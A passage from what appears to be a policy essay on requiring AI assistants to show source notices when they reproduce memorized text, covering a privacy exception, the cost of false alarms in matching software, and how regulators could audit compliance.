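Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of "Atemlos", and it supplies them. The user already knows the song. A notice naming the source might tell them who wrote it, which most listeners don't know, but it wouldn't make the copy lawful or get anyone paid. The songwriter would gain more from a licence between the developer and GEMA, or from a filter that blocked the lyrics.

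In the third case, a user asks about a private person, and the chatbot outputs a memorized email signature with the person's name, employer, home address and mobile number. The number alone is too short to require a notice, but the whole signature might reach fifty tokens. Chatbots also make up phone numbers, so the user can't be sure this one is real. A notice would confirm that the number is real and link to a page that may contain more about the person. If the person had persuaded the website's owner to delete the page, a stalker could learn from the notice which archived copy to look for.

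The duty therefore needs a privacy exception. The deployer should block the signature and show no source, and could report the number of such cases to a privacy regulator. The person concerned has the best reason to know, but the company might have to investigate them to contact them. European data protection law offers a safer route by letting people ask a company what data it holds about them and requiring the answer to include any available information about where the data came from.

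The exception can't cover all personal information, because a GPL file's header contains the authors' names and often their email addresses. Those authors want people to see their names. A workable exception might cover contact details and sensitive facts, but not the names that authors attach to their own published work.

### How false alarms affect users

Research on alarms suggests that users may ignore notices if too many are wrong. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, explain that frequent false alarms can reduce trust and make people slower and less likely to respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of their subjects responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true.

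For a programmer, a false alarm is any notice that needs no action, including a correct match for a trivial exercise such as FizzBuzz. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 suggestions, and 50 of them contain copied code that matters. The software catches 45 of these but also flags some of the 9,950 harmless suggestions. The last column of the table below assumes that the share of notices users act on equals the share that are not false alarms.

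| Harmless suggestions flagged | False notices | Share of notices that are right | Copies users deal with, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 82% | 37 |
| 1% | 100 | 31% | 14 |
| 5% | 498 | 8% | 4 |

If a search caught 45 of the copies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless suggestions, more than two in three of its notices would be wrong, because harmless suggestions outnumber the copies by about 200 to one. A stricter search that caught only 30 of the copies but wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would be right three times in four. Users would then deal with about 23 copies, compared with 14 under the first search. A law that punished every missed match could therefore leave authors worse off.

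Some warning systems in daily use are no more accurate than the middle row. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, a review of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions, found that only 20 to 40 per cent of alerts were right. In one study it covers, doctors who received alerts took 1.6 days longer to stop a harmful treatment, possibly because they were tired of false alerts.

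But people don't always respond as the table assumes. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving studies in which people heeded warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. A programmer can also check a notice by opening the link and comparing the code, whereas a driver approaching a hazard has no time to check a warning. The figures are best read as a reason to count false alarms, but they can't predict how many notices programmers will heed.

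### Checking compliance

A regulator could test compliance by writing distinctive code, publishing it where developers collect training data, and later checking whether the assistant reproduces it and shows a notice. Publishing each passage once would rarely work, since models mostly memorize repeated text. The regulator would have to publish many copies and then wait for the next model to be trained.

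Testing the matching software directly is quicker. The auditor can give it known copies, some with renamed variables, and count how many it flags. If it flags all 300 copies in a random sample, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of copies of that kind. Pasting a function into the chat and asking the assistant to repeat it would be a poor test, because the software might reasonably ignore text that the user supplied.

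These tests wouldn't show which works were missing from the search index. For that, the auditor needs to compare outputs with the training data and count the long matches that had no notice. The developer may consider its data a trade secret, and the deployer's users may not want anyone to read their conversations. The auditor could therefore work on the developer's premises and write its own prompts instead of using users' conversations. Since the choice of prompts strongly affects how much a model reproduces, the regulator should use the same prompts for every company and keep some of them secret.

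Companies could also publish error rates, but a single rate is easy to manipulate. A company could miss no copies by flagging every output, or raise no false alarms by flagging none. It should therefore report both the share of copies it misses and the share of its notices that are correct. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of software that helps sonar operators find mines, suggests that knowing the share of correct alerts may help people judge how far to rely on such a system more than knowing its error rates does.

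A company might still hide its test results or refuse to test its software at all. The European Parliament wants courts to presume that a company used a protected work if it hasn't met its transparency duties, unless the company can prove otherwise. The company would also have to pay a successful rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. A law on match notices could include a similar presumption, so that a company with no test results would have to prove that its software had not missed the GPL authors' function.
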